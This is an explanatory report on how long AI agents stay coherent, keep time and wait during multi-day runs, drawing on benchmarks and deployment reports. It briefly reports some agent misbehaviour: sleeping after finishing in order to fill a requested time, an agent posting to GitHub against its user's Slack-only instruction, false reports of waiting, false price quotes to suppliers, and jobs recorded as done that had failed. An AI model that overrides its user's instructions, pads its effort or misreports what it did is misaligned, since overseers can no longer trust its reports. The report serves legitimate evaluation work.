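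Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that hardly anyone has worked out how long fast AI systems would need to develop specific physical technologies. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number and speed of the AI workers, and then estimating how long development would take. It identifies only one public example of this, another of Binder's designs, which is a simple solar power system that could double in weeks. It also mentions that fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence that factories will.

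Epoch AI defends this kind of calculation with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903, without building a rocket, that liquid fuel could take one into space. No rocket reached space until 41 years later.

### Tasks with no physical step

A task involves waiting for a physical process only if it needs an observation that nobody has made yet or an object that someone has to make or move. Many tasks need neither, including proving a theorem, writing and testing most software, translating a book, searching case law and analysing existing data. Waiting for computer jobs, reviews and approvals can still delay such work.

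The tasks that must wait for physical processes don't always divide neatly by subject. The Decoder says computation alone can verify ideas in mathematics and physics, unlike in biology. That is true of mathematics, but only partly of physics. A calculation can show that a theory is consistent or fits old measurements, but testing a new prediction may require a telescope or an accelerator. And even in biology, an agent can search existing gene sequences for patterns without any lab work.

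Before leaving an agent alone with a project, it therefore helps to separate the physical processes from the design and analysis. An agent working from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. cannot finish a 20-hour incubation. But at *s* = 10, it can do the three days of design and analysis in the ten-round example and have an automated laboratory start the next experiment before anyone arrives.

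## Whether an agent stays coherent over several days

An agent can solve a hard problem that takes a person two hours and still fail at an easy job that lasts a week, such as keeping a small shop stocked. The longer job requires it to keep working from the same goal, instructions and facts all week. METR's tasks mostly test whether an agent can solve hard problems, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay coherent over several days.

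*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that people often confuse. A task is long-horizon if it takes many steps. A model is long-context if it can take in a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available in a later one. A long-context model that keeps nothing between sessions therefore has no long-term memory. Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan.

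### What gets worse as a run gets longer

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Each time the agent acts, the harness sends the model its instructions and the record of the run so far, which grows with every token the model reads or writes. At 84 tokens a second, the median speed of GPT-6 Astra's Fast mode, an agent writing nonstop would produce about 7.3 million tokens in 24 hours. That would fill a one-million-token window seven times, not counting the files and test results the agent reads.

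When the context window is full, the harness drops the oldest text or has the model replace it with a summary. Each summary builds on the last, so a detail left out of one is lost unless it is also in a file. Suppose the harness makes a summary every 200,000 tokens, or 36 times in 24 hours. A detail with a 99% chance of surviving each summary has a 70% chance of surviving all 36. With a 95% chance per summary, it has only a 16% chance. Instructions that the harness sends again in full with every request avoid this risk, so a rule that matters all week belongs in those instructions.

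Many harnesses also let the agent keep notes for later sessions. A note helps only if the agent writes it, finds it again and acts on it. Notes pile up as the agent takes more steps, and some go out of date.

Errors can lead to more errors because a model works from text that includes its own earlier mistakes. If an agent wrongly records that a test passed, it may build its next ten changes on broken code. Every step is another chance to make such an error or to rely on an old one.

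An agent can also drift from its original goal to something that came up along the way. An agent told to speed up a program might spend the night tidying the code instead. Each step can start such a detour, and as the record grows, the goal makes up a smaller share of the text the model reads. A 500-token instruction shrinks from 5% of a 10,000-token record to 0.05% of a million-token one.

The world changes whether the agent is working or waiting. Colleagues edit shared files, prices move and passwords expire. If someone changes the shared code every eight hours on average, an agent doing a 40-hour task at *s* = 5 will encounter an average of one change if the task has no waits, and two if a quarter of the human time is waiting.

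| Problem | Grows mainly with | Same task, agent twice as fast | Same 24 hours, agent twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context window | Tokens | No change | Fills twice as often |
| Details lost in summaries | Tokens | No change | Twice as many summaries |
| Notes missed or out of date | Steps, and elapsed time for facts that change | Slightly better | Worse |
| Errors built on errors | Steps | No change | Twice as many steps |
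| Drift from the goal | Steps and tokens | No change | Worse |
| Changes in the world | Elapsed time | Up to half as many | No change |

Except for changes in the world, these problems therefore follow the same pattern as the failures in Ord's model. A faster agent runs into them sooner, but no more often on a given task.

### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a long series of easy decisions. The agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually took 5 to 10 hours of real time. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could store notes in three kinds of database.

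Most runs used about 25 million tokens, or around 12,500 per message. Presumably that total counts the history again each time the model reads it, so the agents wrote far less new text than that.

In those results, which are now out of date, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and on average its sales stopped after 102 simulated days.

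Most failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. It then treated the resulting error as a crisis, when checking the stock again later would have solved it. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini started writing out its commands as ordinary text and issued no working command for about 1,300 messages.

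A full memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75, so a connection can't be ruled out. In a separate test with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory.

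The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, along with better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and, according to Andon Labs, 60 to 100 million output tokens. That many output tokens would cost at least $3,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, but Andon Labs reports a cost of $810 for a run with Astra, so the token count probably includes text the models read.

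The table below combines that leaderboard with two later updates, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The latter reports the scores as of mid-November.

| Model | Average balance after a simulated year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 新智元 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs |
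| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 (12th place) | 新智元 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Andon Labs |

These balances also depend on business skill. Fable 5.2 had problems besides weak memory. According to 新智元, it placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also correctly suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, so even the leading models could earn far more without becoming more coherent.

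Whether an agent keeps working all year is better evidence of coherence. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with "no signs of performance degradation". The spread of GPT-6 Astra's results supports this. Its average over five runs has a margin of $1,074, or 7%. If one run had ended with nothing, the standard error would have been at least 25% of the average, so none of them can have collapsed completely.

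The models still remember facts poorly. Andon Labs writes that they "misremember prices all the time". The company therefore counts a model's false price quote to a supplier as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure.

Other simulations make the decisions harder. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a startup for 500 simulated days, and most leading models struggle to avoid bankruptcy. The best agents write programs to forecast how many customers will leave and how much cash will remain, so a bankruptcy could come from a bad forecast as easily as from a forgotten plan. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five more simulated shops, from online stores to a supermarket. It also examines how performance changes over time, which is closer to a test of coherence.

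In all these tests, a simulated day takes minutes or less. They show how agents behave over thousands of steps and millions of tokens, but an agent that runs for a real week may also face expired log-ins, machine restarts and people who change their minds.

### Notes that agents write and then ignore

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use their own notes. An agent runs a startup for a simulated year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and pays salaries. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, whose jobs need at least three times as much work as advertised. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failed jobs.

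The model receives only the last 20 turns of its history. Anything older is gone unless the agent wrote it in a notepad. The harness includes the notepad in the model's input on every turn, so the agent never has to search for a note.

Twelve models were run three times each, and five made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's best agents would perform, but the logs are still useful for seeing how notes fail.

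Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had usually identified the dishonest clients by turn 25. But in one run it accepted a job in August from a client on its own blacklist. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that its money would last only a month. With six days of money left, it took a job from a client whose jobs had never succeeded.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for whether the staff could finish a job in time, along with a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. The rule was one turn old and still visible to the model, so this wasn't a failure of memory. The test's standing instructions may partly explain the choice, because they told every model to run several jobs at once when possible. Later its notes did fall out of date, still showing a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

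He and colleagues call notepad use the strongest predictor of success. Better models may take better notes, so this doesn't mean that more notes would have helped the weaker models. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns and averaged $103,000, while GLM-5 wrote 2.7 and made almost 12 times as much.

The researchers also let four of the models see 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three did best with 30 and GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and all four did worse with larger windows. The exact optimum is uncertain because each setting had only three runs, but the result agrees with the one for GPT-4o mini on the vending machine. A larger window keeps more facts available but also gives the model more old text to sort through.

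He and colleagues describe coherence as a chain in which the agent has to notice a fact, record it, retrieve it and act on it. If each step worked 95% of the time, the whole chain would work 81% of the time. The harness does the retrieving in this test, so Grok and Sonnet must have failed at the last step, acting on the fact.

### How early mistakes survive

An agent that acts on a wrong belief often gets a chance to correct it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the first mistake that led to the failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence such as a tool's output or another agent's message contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence.

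In one case, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for Alex to reply. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, although the evidence of both errors was on its screen.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have removed it in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

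The 18% figure is based on only the earliest mistake that contributed to each run's failure. If each failed run had three or four such mistakes at random points, the median position of the earliest would be 16% to 21% of the way through. The finding therefore shows that mistakes can persist for most of a run, but not that the beginning is especially dangerous.

The runs were also short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another, and Claude rather than people annotated them. A run of several days gives an agent far more steps in which to build on an early mistake, but more chances to catch it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the agent checks its beliefs against the files, tests or accounts it is working on.

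### Instructions on long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports a similar weakness in the company's own models, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI then trained a model specifically to remember instructions, and that model stuck to them and to its user's wishes for longer.

This suggests that training can make a model less likely to forget instructions. But OpenAI gives no error rates and doesn't say how long the runs were, so it's unclear whether the trained model would follow an instruction for ten hours or for ten days. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including closer monitoring, and these may explain part of the better behaviour it saw once the model was back in use.

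A model can also depart from an instruction without forgetting it. OpenAI told an agent working on the NanoGPT speedrun to post its results only to Slack. The agent posted to GitHub, which is where the speedrun's rules tell participants to post. OpenAI treats this mainly as a case of excessive persistence, but it also shows how an instruction the agent reads while working can override the one its user gave at the start. On a long run, the agent reads many more files that contain such instructions.

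### Whether memory tools have solved the problem

There is a reasonable case that agents can now largely stay coherent over several days. In 2025, every model on the vending machine test lost coherence in some runs. Now the best models, with better tools for notes and reminders, work steadily through a simulated year. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 spent eight days building a working operating system from an empty folder, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

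That run is weak evidence about whether a single agent stays coherent for days, because Fable coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, each of which could have worked on a small part with a short record. The company also chose to publicise this success, so it may not be typical.

Still, the same model had trouble remembering things while running a vending machine. One likely explanation is that software gives constant feedback. An agent that forgets how one part of an operating system works has to look again when the code fails to compile or a test fails. But if it forgets that a supplier charged $1.35 for a soda last month, it pays too much and gets no error message.

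Memory tools also address only some of the problems. They can preserve details that a summary would drop and carry facts from one session to the next. They don't help when an agent already has the right fact but ignores it, as happened in *YC-Bench* and in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. A note also can't show that the world has changed since the agent wrote it. The agent has to check again, which requires some sense of how much time has passed.

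The evidence therefore supports trusting a current leading agent with a long run when tests or other checks regularly catch its mistakes. For work where a forgotten fact causes no visible error, such as correspondence, purchasing or a literature review, good performance over a few hours is weak evidence that the agent will still perform well on the third day.

### How to test an agent before a long run

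A test of coherence should change only the length of the task and keep its difficulty the same. Suppose the job is to process supplier invoices, each of which takes a person two minutes. At the start, the agent gets a rule that applies throughout, such as holding all payments to a particular supplier. Some early invoices contain facts it will need later, such as an agreed discount. The tester shuffles the other invoices so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones, and runs the agent on batches of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000.

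Plotting the error rate per 100 invoices against their position in the run shows whether the agent is losing track. The share of runs without any errors is misleading, because it falls with length even when the error rate stays constant, as in Ord's model. With an error rate of 0.1% per invoice, 90% of 100-invoice runs would be free of errors, but only 37% of 1,000-invoice runs.

To make sure that length is the cause, the tester can give the last 100 invoices to a fresh agent with correct notes. The results might look like this:

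| Invoices | Errors, steady agent | Errors, agent losing coherence | Errors, fresh agent with correct notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 401–500 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 901–1,000 | 1% | 6% | 1% |

One run is not enough to reliably detect a rise in the error rate. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5% requires about 280 invoices at each position, or three runs. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300, or 23 runs. Both numbers should be higher in practice, because errors within a run are rarely independent. Counting broken rules and forgotten facts separately from ordinary slips also helps, since a rise in the first two is the clearest sign of lost coherence.

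Small changes to the test can separate the causes. Adding irrelevant text to each invoice increases the number of tokens but not the number of steps. Having the agent confirm each field separately adds steps, with little extra text if the confirmations are short. Pausing the run overnight adds elapsed time, and changing a supplier's bank details during the pause changes the facts the agent is working with. If only the padded invoices cause more errors, a shorter record or better summaries should help. If only the pause does, the agent needs to recheck its facts when it resumes.

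The test should be as long as the real run in both steps and tokens. OpenAI likewise concluded that its safety tests should match the length of runs in actual use. Such a test takes less time with a fast agent, which can finish a person's week of invoice work in a day or less.

If the planned run is longer than any test the agent has passed, the safest option is to split it into sessions. An agent that stays coherent for two million tokens but has to write 7.3 million would need four sessions, each starting with a fresh context and a set of notes. Something other than the agent should check the notes before each session starts, because an agent given a wrong plan will keep following it.

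## Whether agents can keep time, wait and resume

An agent on a long run may need to stop by a certain hour, return to a training run when it ends, or notice that yesterday's prices are out of date. Each of these requires knowing roughly how much time has passed, but a language model has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model receives tokens, not seconds, and has no access to its own speed. Writing the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer, but the text would look identical.

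The model therefore has to infer the time from clues. A harness can put the date and time on each message, and an agent can run a command that prints the time. Logs contain clues too, such as file dates or a line stating that a test took 2.34 seconds. Without such clues, models tend to base their estimates on how long tasks take people. When Garikaparthi asked models to predict their own times on 68 short tasks, the median estimate from GPT-5, now an old model, was six times too long. GPT-4o, which is also old, guessed 30 seconds for runs that had taken ten minutes when it worked as an agent.

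### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to machine-learning research. Each agent attempted each task three times from scratch and was told to work for a different length of time on each attempt, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time, and a timer outside their reach recorded how long they ran.

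| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Too short | Too long | Typical miss | Increase in run time when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 × | 12.1 × |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 × | 5.0 × |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 × | 1.9 × |

A typical miss of 2× would mean that runs lasted half or twice as long as they should. The last column compares runs of the same task.

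Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It ran over on 79% of tasks with the shortest requested time and stopped early on 89% of those with the longest. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on short requests.

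To test whether the harness caused the difference, the researchers swapped harnesses on 34 tasks with requests of up to 80 minutes. Fable was on time in 1% of its runs in Codex and 5% in Claude Code. Astra was on time in 61% in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, but even in Claude Code it adjusted to longer requests far more than Fable did in either harness. The gap therefore comes mostly from the model. Part of Astra's drop may come from the provider that served the swapped runs. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through that provider, 7 were on time instead of 12.

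In both harnesses, Fable did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, and counted the requested time from that check. Given 75 seconds for a chemistry question in Codex, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

### Ending on time without working

An agent can also finish early and do nothing until the time is up. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of 49 on-time Astra runs, leaving out the plain questions. In 11, the agent worked until near the end, meaning its result changed in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running. In 24 it rechecked earlier work, which may improve the result, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep. Sol slept in 3 of 13 on-time runs. Fable had only four, but it kept working in all of them.

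More time usually did not improve the score. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest, but each agent scored higher with the longest request on only 23% to 25% of tasks. Scores stayed the same on nearly two thirds of tasks and fell on about 13%. Extra time should seldom make a result worse, so the drops are probably largely due to chance, as are some of the gains. But some tasks do need more time. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when the request was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour.

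There is little evidence about overnight and longer runs. Only four of the 222 tasks had requests beyond 8.3 hours, and each agent ran only once per request. The researchers also used a single wording of the instruction and set every model to its maximum reasoning effort. Astra's 63% is therefore weak evidence that it would work for three days on request.

### Predicting and remembering run times

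The same researchers asked each agent how long a task would take, then ran the task separately with no requested length.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median run time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 × |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 × |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 × |

Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, for short and long tasks alike, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove most of the bias but leave the scatter. Astra's forecasts were much less accurate than its timekeeping, so an agent that stops on time can still be wrong about when it will finish.

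Agents are also a poor source for the speed ratio *s*. In a preliminary study, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled person would need, on average, about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times. These averages are close to the measured ratios for text and code, but individual estimates can be far from them. Fable 5 forecast that rebuilding the program LuaJIT would take it 8 hours and a person 4,000 hours, a ratio of 500.

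Agents are better at estimating how long a finished run took if they can see its log. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7% with the full log. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time clues, its estimates were off by a factor of 5.4. Astra's and Fable's were off by a factor of about 2.6, which was 2.5 and 1.9 times their earlier errors. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, estimates were off by a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

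The edited records also lacked the models' private reasoning, which may explain part of the change. Still, the agents seem to have read the time from their logs, so a harness that summarises a long record should keep the timestamps.

### Old information and approaching deadlines

Even an agent that knows the time may not act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a set of conversations in which an agent has already looked something up, such as a share price, and the user asks about it again later. Human judges decided whether the agent should check again or rely on what it had found, and the researchers kept 3,016 cases where the judges were confident. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on cases that needed a new check with its accuracy on cases that didn't, so random guessing would score 50%.

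The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Most models checked more often with timestamps, even when the old answer was still good. They also checked more often in longer conversations, apparently treating the number of messages as a sign of how old the answer was. That would mislead an agent that has just waited ten hours for a training run, because the wait may add only one message to its record.

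A general reminder about elapsed time barely helped. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3, and extra training greatly improved all the small models Cheng and colleagues trained. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *ChronoState* (2026) gives the model the elapsed time through a hidden channel instead of the prompt.

Agents have similar trouble with deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer in four to six minutes. Pairs using a chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the researchers stated the limit only at the start, and in 32% when every turn showed the time left. The pairs could negotiate well enough to reach a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit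 was a number of turns, but they didn't adapt to the clock.

A repeated reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown. Instructions to keep track of the time raised the same model's success from 2% to 36%, but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 16% to 14%. The study had no human comparison, and an agent might pace itself differently over a whole night. Its results still support showing the agent the remaining time at every step and telling it what to do as time runs out, such as starting no new experiments in the last hour. *Timely Machine* (2026) instead trained models on time budgets, which raised the share of tasks they completed on time, though the gains in accuracy depended on how hard the benchmark was.

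### How agents wait for a long job

According to Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, agents that have to watch for an email or a price drop over several days fail because they don't know when to check. They either check too often or, according to a later Microsoft Research post, "give up after a few attempts". Harnesses handle waiting in several ways, and each can fail.

| Method | What happens during the wait | How it can fail |
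|---|---|---|
| Polling | The agent checks again and again | Costs rise, the record fills up, or the agent runs out of turns |
| Fixed sleep | The agent pauses for a set time | The job crashes after ten minutes and the agent finds out hours later |
| Open call | A program stays connected until the job ends | A restart or lost connection ends the wait |
| Scheduled restart | A timer starts the agent at a set hour | The job is still running, or finished long before |
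| Wake-up on completion | The agent stops, and the harness restarts it when the job ends | The signal never arrives |

Frequent polling reduces delay but uses more tokens. If a job can end at any point between two checks, the agent notices half an interval late on average. In the earlier project with six ten-hour training runs, hourly checks would add about three hours to the 68 hours. Checking every minute would remove nearly all of that delay but require 600 checks per run. At 300 tokens per check, each run would add 180,000 tokens to the agent's record.

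*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to wait during 100 simulated web tasks, such as watching a jobs page and applying when a suitable post appears. One version of the agent could only sleep for a set time and then check again, while the other could wait until the page met a condition. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 cost about ten times as much with the sleep command as with the conditional wait ($4.65 compared with $0.48) and completed fewer tasks (56% compared with 69%).

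Whether an agent can wait for a condition depends on what its harness can detect. According to the data company Narrative's documentation, its platform can wake an agent when one of the platform's own jobs finishes. For work outside the platform, it can only let the agent pause between checks.

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, describe a system in which an agent writes down what it is waiting for and then stops completely. Another agent reads these notes and wakes it when the event occurs. In their simulated tests, the cost of waiting this way stayed flat as waits got longer, while the cost of simple polling rose about 165-fold. The researchers work for Corvic, which makes the system, but they also report that an ordinary program watching the job cost even less. Their system's advantage is that the agent can describe a complicated condition in plain English.

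The system never woke an agent for the wrong event, but it missed 3.6% of the wake-ups it should have sent. If misses are independent, a project with six training runs has a 20% chance of at least one missed wake-up. A signal can also be lost if the job finishes just before the agent starts watching for it. Hunt and colleagues avoid this by checking for earlier events as soon as an agent begins to wait.

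A scheduled restart is a good backup in case an agent misses the signal to wake. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to schedule a long fallback check, rather than poll for work, when the harness will wake it automatically. With a fallback check every two hours, an agent that misses a signal sits idle for at most two hours instead of the rest of the night.

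The agent must then pick up where it left off. If the only record of the wait is in a running program, a restart erases it, and the agent might launch a second copy of a ten-hour job. The agent should therefore save a note of which job is running, where its results will be, and what to do if it succeeds or fails. Hunt and colleagues found that such a note could replace the full history only when it listed the facts the agent needed. The agent should also check the results itself. Three of the 16 real jobs that agents delegated through the board failed, but the board recorded all three as done.

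### Splitting a run into working and idle time

The length of a run therefore has to be divided before it can be converted into human hours. Suppose an agent is told to work for 24 hours, its speed ratio is 5, and its log shows the following:

| Part of the run | Agent's hours | Human working hours replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Work that led to the result | 7 | 35 |
| Waiting for a training run | 10 | 0 |
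| Rechecking finished work | 3 | 0 to 15 |
| Sleeping until the requested time | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 35 to 50 |

Multiplying all 24 hours by 5 would give 120 human hours, more than twice what the log supports. The task's elapsed time includes the training run but not the four hours of sleep, because the agent could have delivered the same result at hour 20.

Sleep commands are easy to find in a log, but the model may still be reasoning during a gap in the visible output. A more direct check is to save a copy of the work every hour and score the copies afterwards. If the copy from hour 17 of a 24-hour run scores as well as the final one, the last seven hours did not improve the score.

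Telling an agent how long to work also ruins a measurement of its speed. Suppose an agent can finish a four-hour human task in 48 minutes but is told to work for four hours. If it obeys, it appears to be only as fast as a person. Tests of *s* should therefore not specify a working time.

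## Checking the estimate against real long runs

Reports of agents that ran for hours or days offer a way to check the formula, but a run's length alone reveals little about how much work the agent did. Six questions help to make such a claim usable:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Was it one agent or many? | Ten agents can do up to ten days of one agent's work in a day, so the result doesn't show how fast one agent is. |
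| Was the agent working or idle? | Ten hours of sleep replace no human working hours. |
| How many messages did people send? | A 72-hour run with a message every two hours is closer to 36 two-hour runs. |
| What did the run produce? | Without a finished result, there is nothing to compare with a person's work. |
| Who checked it? | The agent's own claim to have finished is weak evidence. |
| How long would a person have needed? | Without this figure, nobody can calculate a speedup. |

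Counting messages can miss supervision, because a person may watch an agent without typing. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests many were still watching.

### How long coding agents run in everyday use

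Anthropic timed each turn in ordinary Claude Code sessions, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because it didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks better models explain only part of the rise, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

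The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same chart shows a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic contrasts a 99.9th-percentile turn length of about 42 minutes with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon is about seven times as long, but it is measured in a person's working time, while the turn length is elapsed time. At *s* = 5 and with no waits, an agent finishes a five-hour task in one hour, so it would do 3.5 human hours of work in a 42-minute turn. If it spent 60% of the turn waiting for tools, as it plausibly might in a long turn, and a person would wait just as long, the turn would cover about 1.8 human hours.

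The conditions also differ, because METR gives agents long tasks and nobody interrupts them, while most Claude Code requests are probably small. These two numbers are therefore poor evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, though the conclusion may be true. Anthropic writes in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two numbers.

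Turns can also get shorter as models get faster. Suppose a turn takes 40 minutes, 30 generating text and 10 running tests. A service that generates text 2.5 times as fast, like the fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, cuts the turn to 22 minutes. The turn is 45% shorter, although the agent does the same work just as independently. Sharing the work among several subagents shortens the turn further, and a slower test suite lengthens it.

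Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives later figures, for Claude Code use in spring 2026. The table also includes logs from 43 developers, which Zhu and colleagues analysed.

| Data | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | about 45 s | not given | over 45 min |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | 1 min | 27 min | 94 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | 38 s | 44 min | not given |

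The longest turns may not have doubled in length between January and spring, since Jellyfish's data come from different users. Its method also adds a minute to every turn, so the lowest median it could report is one minute. Its times also include gaps when the agent was inactive. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment. Another kept checking something every ten minutes and never produced any output.

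The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people started using it, but had settled near 90 by late April. That is within Opus 4.6's range of 70 to 100 minutes, so the early peak was a poor guide to normal use.

The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.4 commits (saved changes to the code) each, so at least 60% of them had none, although some of that work may have been saved later. Jellyfish Research classes 83% of these turns as having low supervision, but its definition allows a person to be active for up to 30% of the time, or 28 minutes of a 94-minute turn.

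### Claims of runs lasting a day or more

In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, a single agent ran for 24 hours with a computer, $350, a simple iPhone app and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. It made 1,129 tool calls, or one every 77 seconds on average. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. At *s* = 5, 24 hours of work would replace 120 human hours, or three working weeks. But the agent spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and five new users would not justify three weeks of a developer's pay. The formula estimates how much work fits into a run and does not measure how useful that work is.

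In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. None earned any revenue, and almost all were idle for most of the time. One model, Muse, was idle for over 40 hours in a row, so its 72-hour run contained less than 32 hours of work.

Companies' claims about their own agents usually come with less detail. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that Monks, a marketing agency, has had coding agents run for 36 to 48 hours, and that large projects can take several days. Staff write the requirements in advance. On the longer projects, several agents divide the work, test their code and review each other's. Wesley ter Haar, the agency's chief AI and revenue officer, said the agents made no mistakes in the 36-to-48-hour runs, but the article doesn't describe a finished product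 or any outside check.

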